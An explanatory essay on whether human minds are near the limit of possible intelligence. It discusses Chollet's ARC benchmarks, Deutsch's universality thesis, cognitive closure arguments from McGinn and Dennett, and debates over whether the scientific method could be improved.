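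Some people reach a similar conclusion from what AI has done so far. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* says that machines smarter than us have arrived and that daily life has barely changed. One explanation it mentions is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Another, from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, is that governance and other frictions get in the way. We would expect little change in daily life under either explanation, so the lack of change is weak evidence that human minds are near a limit.

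### What the ARC puzzles show about people

The main evidence for Chollet's view comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles he published with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or pick out the most common shape. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw its partner exactly. The original set had 1,000 puzzles, 400 for training and 600 for evaluation.

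Towell puts the average human score at about 85 per cent, which shows that people can learn a new rule from very few examples. But Chollet chose the puzzles so that people could solve them. He reports that at least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. A puzzle that an ideal reasoner could solve but none of the three could would have failed this check. Chollet also reports that he had not yet collected enough data to study human performance statistically.

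The format also limits how inefficient people can appear. Nobody can work out a puzzle's rule from less than one example, so a person who solves a typical puzzle from three or four examples uses at most about four times the minimum. This limit comes from the puzzles, because a test that provides three examples could never include a rule that takes people 10,000 examples to learn.

People also bring much knowledge to the test. Chollet designed ARC around what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, a set of assumptions that humans seem to be born with. We expect objects to hold together and persist and agents to pursue goals, and we have a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. His formula includes this knowledge in P, so a person who solves a puzzle from three examples has used much more information than the examples contain. Chollet admits that measuring all of a learner's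 prior knowledge would usually be impractical. Like the Legg–Hutter score, the formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can use it to calculate exactly how far humans are from the maximum.

In remarks on Willison's weblog, Chollet calls the first set of puzzles the most basic test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) that he could design. A system that fails can barely adapt to anything new, while one that passes has shown only that it has some fluid intelligence. By the same reasoning, people who pass have shown only that they have some fluid intelligence.

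For several years, people did much better than machines on ARC, but this showed only that people were closer to the optimum than those machines were. Machines have since caught up on the first set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model of that name, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 97.5 per cent. That is above Towell's figure for people, although the two figures may come from different selections of puzzles. The score doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently than people do, because the model had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

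The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of game-like puzzles that players must work out as they play. Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that, according to Chollet, even the best models scored below 1 per cent. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) says that humans can solve all of the games. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent. In September, the foundation published two results from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available.

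The model was the same in both cases, so the software around it caused the difference of 37 percentage points. This fits Chollet's distinction between intelligence and memory, but also means a score doesn't isolate the efficiency he wants to measure. The test also can't show how much better than humans a player could be at these games, because people already solve them all.

To test Chollet's claim about humans, we would have to compare them with the best possible learner instead of with machines. The computer scientist Hector Zenil, of King's College London, has led work on a test of this general kind for AI. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that most tests, including ARC, reflect what we expect of an intelligent human. His team's standard is an ideal system that predicts everything predictable and recognises the rest as random. Zenil defines superintelligence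 as flawless and superhuman, so humans fall short of his standard by definition, but their scores on such tasks would show by how much.

### Problems that evolution did not pose

Towell accepts that humans are close to the bound on learning from few examples, which concedes more than the ARC results justify. But he argues that this is true only for problems like those our ancestors faced. People can consciously consider only about seven things at once, so they have to simplify. He thinks this suited ancestral life, which involved keeping track of about seven people, toolmaking steps or landmarks. It would work badly when hundreds of variables interact and no small group of them reveals the pattern.

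He offers no evidence that ancestral problems came in sevens. He also relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, but they can't show which problems in our world are hard for us. We can still test his central claim. If human ability depends on a fit with evolved problems, people should do much worse when a problem is put in an unfamiliar form, even if the new form is no harder for a reasoner without human habits.

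Chollet describes two cases where this happens. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small number of dots on a page. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. People are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. He attributes this to brain systems that evolved for navigating on the ground.

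These cases support Towell, though they are about solving problems rather than learning from examples. Someone looking for the longest route already has all the information, and the difficulty is searching through the possibilities. The string of digits with the hidden rule is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence, and most people would do very badly on that too.

ARC can't settle the matter, because it uses only the kinds of knowledge that both Chollet and Towell expect people to be good at, but a modified version might. One could take a puzzle on a 10-by-10 grid and move every square to a new position, using the same simple rule for every grid. This would lose no information, and an ideal reasoner would need only a little more evidence to allow for the rearrangement. Most people would presumably see scattered coloured squares and give up.

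Chollet has a reply, because he holds that learners can be compared fairly only if they have similar priors and work on the same range of tasks. He compares the mind to the human body, which evolved on the African savannah and can climb Everest or swim across a lake, but would not survive on Venus. The mind can likewise learn algebra and the piano, but is unsuited to most conceivable tasks. If he means that humans are close to the best possible learner with human priors working on human problems, the rearranged grids don't refute him. But that is a much weaker claim than saying humans are near a ceiling on intelligence. A mind with different priors could be far better at a science whose patterns look like noise to us.

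Towell's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. He argues that nobody could hold in mind all the ways that thousands of parts of a protein can affect one another's positions. AlphaFold shows that a machine can reach a level of skill that an unaided person can't. However, it learned from more than 100,000 known structures, so it is not an example of learning from little evidence. In Chollet's terms, it shows that human potential is limited on this task, but it doesn't show how efficiently humans learn.

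Towell also points to hunches. An experienced mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. Towell suggests that the brain has found a pattern too complicated for conscious thought and can pass it on only as a feeling. If so, people already detect things that they can't reason about. The mechanic can still act on the hunch, but colleagues can't check it or build on it, which is a serious handicap in science.

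Towell concludes that no form of intelligence is best overall, and that different forms have different blind spots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Minds face such trade-offs once they can't improve at one thing without getting worse at another, but Towell gives no reason to think that humans have reached that point.

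### Whether intelligence is bound to its situation

Chollet argued for a different kind of limit in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that general intelligence doesn't exist, because every intelligent system is specialised for its own situation, such as being an octopus or being human. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces Chollet's summary, which adds that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve little more.

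One of Chollet's two main illustrations was that a new human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control eight arms, because it expects hands, a mouth that can suck and eyes in a moving head. The other was that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that no mind works equally well in every conceivable universe, but argues that some minds work in many more situations than others. Humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, though neither evolved there. Scientific reasoning works on the Moon because the same laws apply there as on Earth.

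He makes the point precisely by comparing methods for predicting coin tosses. One method always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, and no method can do better on a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the bias from the tosses so far, does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn any other bias. Unlike Laplace's rule, a person can notice that heads comes up on every third toss. On that sequence, the rule settles on a probability of one third for heads and keeps losing about 0.92 bits per toss, while the person soon loses almost nothing. Solomonoff induction would be more general still.

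This example also applies to Chollet's later claim about the ball. The 73-per-cent method is a perfect sphere in a world of coins with that bias, yet it is the least intelligent of the four. So a mind can be optimal for its own situation and still handle a far narrower range of situations than others. A commenter in the discussion thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point by noting that even AIXI would count as "highly specialized" in the problem of being AIXI. If every possible mind is specialised in this sense, calling the human mind specialised does not show how it compares with the others.

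Yudkowsky also disputes the examples. The part of the brain that controls movement might be unable to adapt to an octopus's body, but people could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a control panel, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. Children have nearly always grown up among other people, so there was no evolutionary pressure for brains that can develop without company. The failure of isolated children to develop normally therefore doesn't show that a brain that could do so is impossible, or that most of our intelligence is stored outside us.

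His example of a mind without inherited culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. Human players learn from other players and from records of earlier games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. But it played nearly five million games in that time, many more than a human professional could play in a lifetime. By Chollet's measure, much of the program's skill came from experience, and the professional may still learn more efficiently.

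## Whether some truths are beyond any human mind

Chollet's claim is about how well people learn from evidence. The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim about what they can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people have universality, the ability to understand anything that any mind could understand, given enough time and memory. Some philosophers believe instead that the human mind, by its nature, cannot grasp certain truths, a condition they call cognitive closure.

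If Deutsch is right, other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, whereas his opponents' view implies that some other mind could understand things no human ever will.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch asks what a mind that could grasp them would have that ours lacks. If the answer is speed or memory, tools can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries and computers do now. In other respects, he says, our brains are already universal in the same sense as a universal Turing machine. A person with the rules of such a machine and enough paper could work through any program step by step, even a simulation of a cleverer brain.

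The alternative is that the better mind has an ability no tool could supply. Deutsch thinks this means accepting a realm that only superhumans can explain, which he considers no better than believing in the Greek gods or anything else supernatural.

Computation is only part of Deutsch's case, because he is mainly interested in explanations. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* for Physics Today, writes that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. A good explanation is hard to change without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld, but a story about another god would have worked equally well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is harder to replace because it also explains why Australia has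 summer in December. Deutsch believes that every regularity in nature has an explanation and that people can find it.

Deutsch doesn't think there is a ceiling on knowledge. According to Barnum, Deutsch expects new problems to keep arising as long as people solve the old ones. Humans could therefore have the best possible kind of mind and still know almost nothing of what there is to know. Similarly, a 1980s home computer with enough extra memory could run any program that a modern one can, yet programmers will never run out of programs to write.

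Some people who accept universality conclude that the median human is closer to the best possible mind of finite size than to a honeybee. People can learn to follow arbitrary instructions, which bees can't, and on this view no comparable step remains above us. Extra speed would also help less than we might expect, because planning often means searching through combinations of options, and their number multiplies with every step. If each step offers 10 options, a mind a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead.

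That is correct for a planner who examines every option, but a cleverer planner would ignore the bad ones. Suppose two players can each examine a million sequences of moves. One considers 10 options at each step and can see 6 steps ahead. The other can tell at a glance that all but two of the options at each step are hopeless, and can see about 20 steps ahead. They think equally fast, so the difference comes entirely from judgement. Even if there is no further step like the one from bee to human, there could be a lot of room for better judgement.

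### Running a program and inventing it

A person can follow a program without understanding what it does. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering questions written in Chinese. His replies might convince people outside that he knew the language, but he wouldn't understand a word. Likewise, a person who simulated a cleverer brain on paper would have no idea what the brain was thinking. The simulation would also be very slow. If the brain performs 10^15 simple operations a second and the person performs one, simulating a single second of its thought would take about 32 million years.

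Being able to run any program also does little to help a person find the right one. Anyone can write down any string of 1,000 binary digits in about a quarter of an hour. One of these strings might be a program for an unknown law of physics, but there are about 10^301 of them. With unlimited time, a person could try them all and keep the ones that fit the data. This search requires no insight, so if physicists were judged by what they could find with unlimited time, anyone patient enough to do it would rank equal to Einstein.

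Deutsch accepts that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. If a computer could also reproduce everything people do with tools, Putnam's diagonal argument implies that there is a computable sequence people would never learn to predict, even with unlimited time. This matters little in practice, because nature is unlikely to contain a sequence that simulates the whole of human science and reverses its predictions. The argument counts against the claim that people could discover every pattern unaided, but it leaves open whether they could follow any explanation someone gave them.

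The charge of supernaturalism is weaker, because an explanation can exist without our being able to grasp it. Some philosophers believe, for example, that consciousness has a natural explanation that humans will never understand. A chimpanzee would be wrong to argue that if quantum theory were beyond chimpanzees, the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch would reply that people are universal and chimpanzees are not, but this assumes the claim he set out to prove.

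### Where universality would begin

Deutsch thinks a small change can make a system universal in a single jump, and he illustrates this with numerals. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number. He thinks our ancestors' minds made a similar jump, and that a true artificial intelligence would have to make it too.

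It is hard to say where this jump occurs in people. A newborn baby understands no physics, and some adults never learn to use decimals despite years of patient teaching. If universality is all or nothing, a child must acquire it at some moment, and some level of ability must separate the adults who have it from any who don't, but nobody has said where these points are. If universality comes in degrees, even the cleverest people may not have all of it. Deutsch could answer that adults who fail at decimals lack interest or background knowledge, not capacity. This is surely true of many, but he could explain away any failure in the same way, which makes the claim hard to test.

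Numerals also show that universality is always relative to some range of things. The ten digits can express every whole number, but expressing one third exactly requires a notation for fractions, and the square root of 2 requires yet another notation. Turing precisely defined the range for computers and proved that one machine covers all of it. Nobody has defined the range of what can be understood, so there is no similar proof that the human mind covers it.

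### Explanations that take too long

Suppose an explanation has a trillion steps and each takes a second to follow. One person would need about 32,000 years to read it. Ten thousand people could share the work and finish in a little over three years, but each would have followed only a ten-thousandth of it.

Passing the work from one generation to the next may not help either. Suppose learning a result takes a tenth as long as discovering it, and a scientist has 40 years to study and work. Learning a subject that contains 400 years of work would then take a whole career. An explanation that took 1,000 years to work out would take 100 years to learn, so no single person could grasp it, although someone who thought ten times as fast could manage up to 4,000 years' worth. Better teaching would raise the limit, as it has in calculus, which teenagers now learn, but some explanations may be impossible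 to shorten.

Delay can also make a problem permanently unsolvable. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that people may have to solve some problems to preserve the conditions for solving others. A civilisation that needs a century to work out how to deflect an asteroid will never finish if the asteroid arrives in fifty years.

### Whether notebooks can replace working memory

Deutsch argues that tools can make up for limited memory, and quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Towell objects that people are limited by how many variables they can relate at once, not by how many they can store. Someone with 500 variables in a notebook can still relate only about seven at a time, however good the notes are.

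There are too many combinations to check by hand. Five hundred variables form about 125,000 pairs, which a patient person could check, but about 1.5 × 10^15 groups of seven, which would take some 47 million years to check at one group per second.

Some patterns can't be found by looking at only a few parts at a time. Suppose 20 switches are set at random, and a lamp is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Someone who can see only 19 of the switches can't predict the lamp better than chance, because the last switch is equally likely to be up or down and its position determines whether the lamp is on. Studying the switches seven at a time would therefore never reveal the rule.

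But a person who knows the rule can easily apply it without holding 20 things in mind, by going along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. A computer can also work out which switches matter, even among 500, if someone tells it to look for an odd-or-even rule. So Towell is wrong if he means that nobody can find a pattern in 500 variables by working step by step. The hard part is thinking of the right type of rule, as it was with the string of digits that looked like coin tosses.

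People can also hold more in working memory by chunking, which means treating several items as one. Few people could remember the digits 149162536496481 after one reading, but anyone who notices that they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9 has only one thing to remember. Chunks can contain smaller chunks. If each chunk holds seven, four levels cover 2,401 items. Engineers design cars this way. Someone working on the whole car can treat the engine as a single part with a certain weight and power, and ignore its valves.

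Chunking works when the details inside a chunk rarely matter outside it. It fails when every part affects every other, which is how Towell describes protein folding. A computer can still do the calculation, but its user may not understand why the answer is correct, so tools are a much better substitute for working memory when we want answers than when we want to understand them.

### The case for cognitive closure

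The linguist Noam Chomsky divides the things that puzzle us into problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he considers the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached the same conclusion without appealing to evolution. He argued that every finite thinking system has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

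Fodor's argument is incomplete, because having a structure doesn't by itself make a mind more limited than other minds. A universal Turing machine has a simple, fixed structure, yet with enough memory it can run any program. Fodor would have to show that the particular structure of the human brain prevents us from understanding some truths.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn tries to show that no human mind can understand how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the ways it forms concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, although electrons are real. He also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as Hume thought ours did. Such a mind might see water freeze and wonder why,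 but could never form the idea of a molecule.

McGinn thinks we are in a similar position. Some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, and we can look for it in two ways. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain from outside shows us cells and chemicals, and he argues that the concepts we form to explain those will never explain experience.

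McGinn supports this with an argument about bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. A complete theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, and to understand it we would need a concept of what their experience is like. He believes nobody can form this concept without having such experiences, and concludes that the theory is beyond us. At most, this shows that we couldn't understand the part about bats, and a theory of human experience might still be within our reach. Someone blind from birth can also learn a great deal about how eyes and brains distinguish colours without ever seeing them.

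David Wolpert (2022), who proved the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, is more concerned with things we can't even conceive of. A single-celled paramecium has no notion of a question, let alone the answers to ours. In a version of his essay quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert suspects that his dog can't imagine that the metal can containing its food comes from rock. He considers language perhaps our most important mental tool, but also "horribly limited". Human mathematics and science consist of finite strings of symbols, and he asks whether reality happens to fit this form or whether we just can't conceive of the parts that don't. He also asks whether tools give us new kinds of ability or only extend those we already have.

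It is hard to see how anyone could answer Wolpert. If the physical world is computable, finite strings of symbols can describe how all of it behaves, and we lose little by being limited to them. But our evidence that the world is computable comes from theories we wrote as finite strings. A part of the world that such strings couldn't describe might look to us like pure chance. Wolpert suggests we might escape our limits by meeting an alien intelligence, or by building a hyper-computer to investigate what we can't comprehend.

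### Understanding a question but not its answer

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a later book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) finds the monkey example unconvincing. He argues that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the questions about them any more than the answers, whereas we do understand the questions about consciousness. He says a convincing case for closure would need an actual creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer.

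Understanding a mathematical question doesn't guarantee that we could take in the answer. Anyone can understand the question of whether four colours are enough for every map if countries that share a border must differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they are, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and every proof found since has also relied on a computer. The question of whether chess is a draw is just as easy to understand, but the shortest proof of the answer may be far too long for anyone to read. The obstacle in these examples is length, which more time and memory would overcome, whereas McGinn believes that no amount of either would help us with consciousness.

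Dennett also points out that Chomsky and Fodor admire the human ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If we can understand all of them, he asks, why not the sentences that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness? But this unlimited ability is an idealisation. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught died" is grammatical, yet most people can't follow it until they work out on paper that a dog chased a cat, which had caught a mouse, which died. Knowing the grammar of a sentence also doesn't supply the concepts needed to understand it. A medieval monk who read that electrons have spin could have recognised the sentence as grammatical without knowing what it meant.

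Dennett's main objection was that people have always extended their brains with tools, so nobody can find the outer limits of human thought by considering unaided brains. He granted that the brains we are born with probably couldn't grasp even long division without something to write on. He also complained that McGinn had ignored new concepts from cognitive science that were just the sort needed to explain consciousness. Some 35 years later, researchers still disagree about what consciousness is, so his optimism was at least premature, but the delay doesn't show that the problem is insoluble.

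### Theories that nobody can picture

Boudry and colleagues think that believers in closure confuse representational access, the ability to develop an accurate scientific theory of something, with imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that theory.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but we can work out its properties. The number of corners doubles with each added dimension, from 2 for a line to 4 for a square, 8 for a cube and 16 for a tesseract. Four edges meet at each corner of a tesseract and each edge joins two corners, so it has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

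Quantum mechanics creates a dilemma for McGinn. It makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands it. If we are cognitively closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with excellent science, and we might one day have an equally good theory of consciousness. If we are not, then our bafflement about consciousness is weak evidence of closure, because quantum mechanics baffles us too. Boudry and colleagues add that intuition can improve with practice. Experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they calculate it, and most people no longer find it absurd that the Earth moves.

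They also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reasoned that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects and would never understand curved space-time. Our brains have hardly changed since then, yet physicists now use curved space-time to make satellite navigation work. The example is a good reason not to be confident that a truth is beyond us. But history can't show that every truth is within our reach, because we only know about the strange theories that people managed to discover.

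Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, could bring us closer to a solution. Nobody could show this, nor could anyone show that some combination will always work. They admit that inquiry might one day end, but they expect each advance to require more effort than the last, with no definite point at which progress must stop.

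This position is more modest than Deutsch's. Deutsch wants explanations that people understand and, as Barnum notes, rejects the idea that theories are mainly tools for prediction. If a computer produced a theory that predicted everything about some part of the world but that nobody could follow, Boudry and colleagues could say that we had representational access without imaginative understanding. Deutsch would have to say that somebody could eventually understand the theory. Boudry and colleagues also count the shared knowledge of a community as understanding. They say that probably no single scientist knows every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but that physicists collectively do. This doesn't show that one mind could hold it all.

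### Slower or never

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate what people could never understand from what would take them too long to understand. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human could do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily faster.

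Deutsch can accept minds that are faster or more numerous than ours. He would also accept many of the minds that Bostrom calls quality superintelligences, because Bostrom's definition is about what humans can do in practice. For example, a mind with a better way of thinking might find in an afternoon an explanation that would take humanity a million years. Bostrom and Deutsch could agree on every fact about this mind and disagree only about how to describe it. Bostrom would say that it differs from us in quality, while Deutsch, who allows people unlimited time, would say that we could find the explanation too.

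Human cognition could therefore be universal without being the best possible. It falls short of the best if some other mind could do better in the time available.

The remaining dispute is whether there is any explanation that a person couldn't understand even with unlimited time, perfect tools and a patient teacher who already understood it. Deutsch thinks there isn't, while McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness is one. A dog that studied for a million years would presumably still not learn algebra, which gives some support to the idea that some truths are beyond a given kind of mind, however much time it has. Deutsch can reply that dogs, unlike people, can't follow arbitrary instructions or create explanations. The best evidence would come from a mind far better than ours trying to teach us. If it could reliably use a theory but repeatedly failed to teach it to anyone, it would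 become more likely that the theory is beyond human minds, though the lesson might just be too long for a human life.

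## Whether the scientific method could be improved on

Deutsch's argument gives people unlimited time, but what they find out in a limited time depends on their method as well as their minds. The scientific method has three layers, and each could be better or worse. The first is the logic of testing, which determines how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. The second is the choice of which hypotheses to consider and which experiments to run. The third is the institutions that fund, publish and reward research.

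A drug trial involves all three. If 60 of 100 treated patients recover and only 45 of 100 untreated ones do, statisticians can work out how strong this evidence is. But somebody first had to choose the drug from thousands of candidates, and a journal may print a favourable result and turn down an unfavourable one. The statistics can be correct even if the drug was a poor choice and three earlier trials failed and were never published.

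### Why science is unlikely to be the best by default

Bostrom's point that humans were the first species able to build a civilisation, not the best suited to it, also applies to science. Modern science is about 400 years old and has never had a comparable rival. Scientists in every country belong to one tradition, with similar degrees, journals and grants, so nobody can see what a separately developed science would have achieved. Science did work better than astrology and arguing from ancient texts, but outperforming such weak methods isn't evidence that it is near the limit of how good a method can be.

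The method is also still changing. A trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, usually considered the first modern randomised trial, was published in 1948. The journal Nature made peer review a formal requirement only in 1973, and leading medical journals began to insist in 2005 that researchers register trials before starting them. If these changes were improvements, it would be a strange coincidence if the last possible improvement had just been made.

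Many rules of science exist to guard against human failings. In a double-blind trial the doctors don't know which patients have received the drug, because doctors who know tend to see the improvement they hope for. Researchers state their predictions in advance because anyone who has seen a result can easily believe they expected it. An experimenter incapable of self-deception could drop both precautions. Other rules would still be useful, such as allocating patients to groups at random, which prevents favouritism but also tends to balance differences between the groups that the experimenter doesn't know about.

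This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it doesn't say how much, or in which layer.

### Yudkowsky on science and Bayes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Dilemma*, argues that the rules of science conflict with probability theory even when scientists follow them perfectly. The rules require a new theory to make a new prediction that distinguishes it from the old one, and scientists then choose between the two by experiment. A theory that makes no new predictions can't replace an established one, even if it is much simpler. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, favours the shorter of two hypotheses even if both predict the same data.

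His test case comes from quantum mechanics, which describes a particle by a wave function that can spread over several possibilities at once. An equation governs how the wave function changes, yet anyone who measures the particle finds a single result. In the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, measuring the particle makes the wave function collapse at random to one possibility. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the equation always holds and the wave function never collapses. The measuring device and the person reading it then also enter several states, one for each possible result, and these quickly stop affecting one another. This many-worlds interpretation gives the same probabilities as the Copenhagen interpretation for every experiment performed so far.

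Yudkowsky regards many-worlds as strictly simpler because it is the same theory without the collapse rule. He says one could write both hypotheses as programs and "count the lines of code". If the collapse rule took 50 extra bits, for example, the odds would be about 10^15 to 1 in favour of many-worlds before any experiment. He thinks that physicists who reject many-worlds because it makes no new predictions are following the rules of science, and that the rules are therefore at fault.

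He also points out that collapse had the advantage only because somebody happened to propose it first. If Everett's idea had come in 1925 and collapse thirty years later, the same rule would have favoured many-worlds. This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Multiplying odds gives the same answer whatever order people propose the hypotheses in, so a rule whose result depends on the order can't be the best use of evidence. The method of Putnam's imagined scientist, who always uses the earliest proposal that fits the data, has the same defect.

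Yudkowsky does not think scientists should simply drop their rules. He says science began as a rebellion against people who trusted their own armchair wisdom, and that the insistence on experiment stops anyone from adding angels to a theory because angels seem reasonable. In his next post, he explains how the rules put human stubbornness to use. Scientists who badly want to prove their own theories right can win only by making a prediction that might fail, and others must be able to repeat the result. This makes the community somewhat more reliable than its members. In *Science Isn’t Strict Enough*, he adds that perfect Bayesians would not need a social process of science, but that Bayesian reasoning is much harder to use than the ordinary rules.

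The claim about perfect Bayesians goes too far, because two perfect reasoners can start with different odds if they use different universal machines to measure simplicity. Suppose one puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 for a theory and the other at 1,000 to 1 against. Neither can persuade the other by appealing to simplicity, because that is what they disagree about. An experiment that provides 20 bits of evidence for the theory multiplies both odds by about a million, so the sceptic ends up at about 1,000 to 1 in favour. Decisive experiments are therefore useful to any community whose members start from different assumptions, even if they all reason perfectly.

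His other complaint concerns the second layer. The rules of science let a researcher test any hypothesis, however unpromising, so long as the test is fair. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Faster Than Science*, science depends on some people recognising good hypotheses before the experiments are done, because in many cases nobody could find the right one by accident. If there were a billion possible hypotheses and a laboratory could test one a day, testing them all would take 2.7 million years. Someone has to reduce the billion to a shortlist of perhaps ten. That reduction accounts for about 27 of the 30 bits of information needed to single out one hypothesis, and experiments supply only the last three or so. Scientific training teaches researchers a lot about testing hypotheses but very little about how to draw up the shortlist.

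### A test case without an answer

Many-worlds is a poor test case because nobody can yet tell whether Yudkowsky is right about it. Anyone who claims that a method can reach the truth ahead of the evidence should cite cases where later evidence supported its conclusions, as well as cases where it didn't.

Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality* reports a 2025 Nature survey of more than 1,100 physicists, in which 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation and 15 per cent favoured many-worlds. The survey doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because by his account people who follow the wrong rules should be expected to disagree like this, but it doesn't support him either.

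It is also less clear than Yudkowsky suggests which program is shorter. He did not write either one out. In Solomonoff induction, a program has to print what one observer sees, not everything that exists. After 1,000 measurements with two equally likely results each, a collapse program needs 1,000 bits to specify which results occurred, and a many-worlds program needs the same number to specify which branch to report. But the many-worlds program also needs a way to find observers in the wave function and give each branch the right probability, and physicists and philosophers still argue about where those probabilities come from. Also, a 50-bit difference in length on one universal machine could disappear on another.

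Some versions of the collapse theory do make their own prediction, that sufficiently large objects collapse without being measured. In 2019 researchers in Vienna and Basel showed that molecules of about 2,000 atoms still behave like waves. If experiments keep showing this with larger objects, the results will be increasingly hard to reconcile with such theories. Yudkowsky has said he expects that experiments could eventually test the matter. If so, physicists who wait for the result will learn the truth later than they could have, but they will still learn it.

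### Strevens on why a narrow rule works

The philosopher Michael Strevens agrees with much of Yudkowsky's description but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he argues that modern science owes its success to what he calls the iron rule, which requires scientists to settle their disputes by empirical testing alone. They may let beauty, religion or philosophy guide them in private, as many great scientists have, but they may not use these as arguments in scientific papers.

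Strevens considers the rule irrational because it excludes considerations that might be relevant. If beautiful theories in physics have tended to be true, then beauty is evidence, and a perfectly rational inquirer would use it. He thinks the exclusion works because it leads clever people to put their ambition into collecting data, which is the only way to win a dispute under the rule. If elegant argument could also win, they would spend their lives on it, as clever people did for two thousand years.

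His example is the race between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally to identify a hormone the brain uses to control the thyroid gland. For more than a decade, Guillemin's team processed brain tissue from enormous numbers of slaughtered sheep, and Schally's team did the same with pigs, to obtain tiny amounts of the hormone. The two men shared half of a Nobel Prize in 1977. Hardly anyone would do such tedious work if they could earn the same reward by writing a persuasive essay.

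Strevens's evidence is historical, and there has been only one scientific revolution. Printing, better instruments and growing wealth arrived at about the same time as the iron rule, so nobody can check whether science would have failed without it. Even so, his account gives a strong reason not to relax the rule for people. Supporters of a theory nearly always find it simple and beautiful, and if they could win by saying so, they would have less reason to look for a decisive experiment.

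Strevens's explanation of the rule depends on human motives, and he grants that the rule discards evidence, so his explanation does not show that the rule is best for every reasoner. A mind willing to process a million sheep brains just because the answer was worth having could use every relevant consideration and still do the measurements. His view therefore implies that science is well adapted to humans and, for that reason, probably not the best possible method.

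### Theories nobody had thought of

A test can only compare theories that someone has proposed. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their own time supported equally well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

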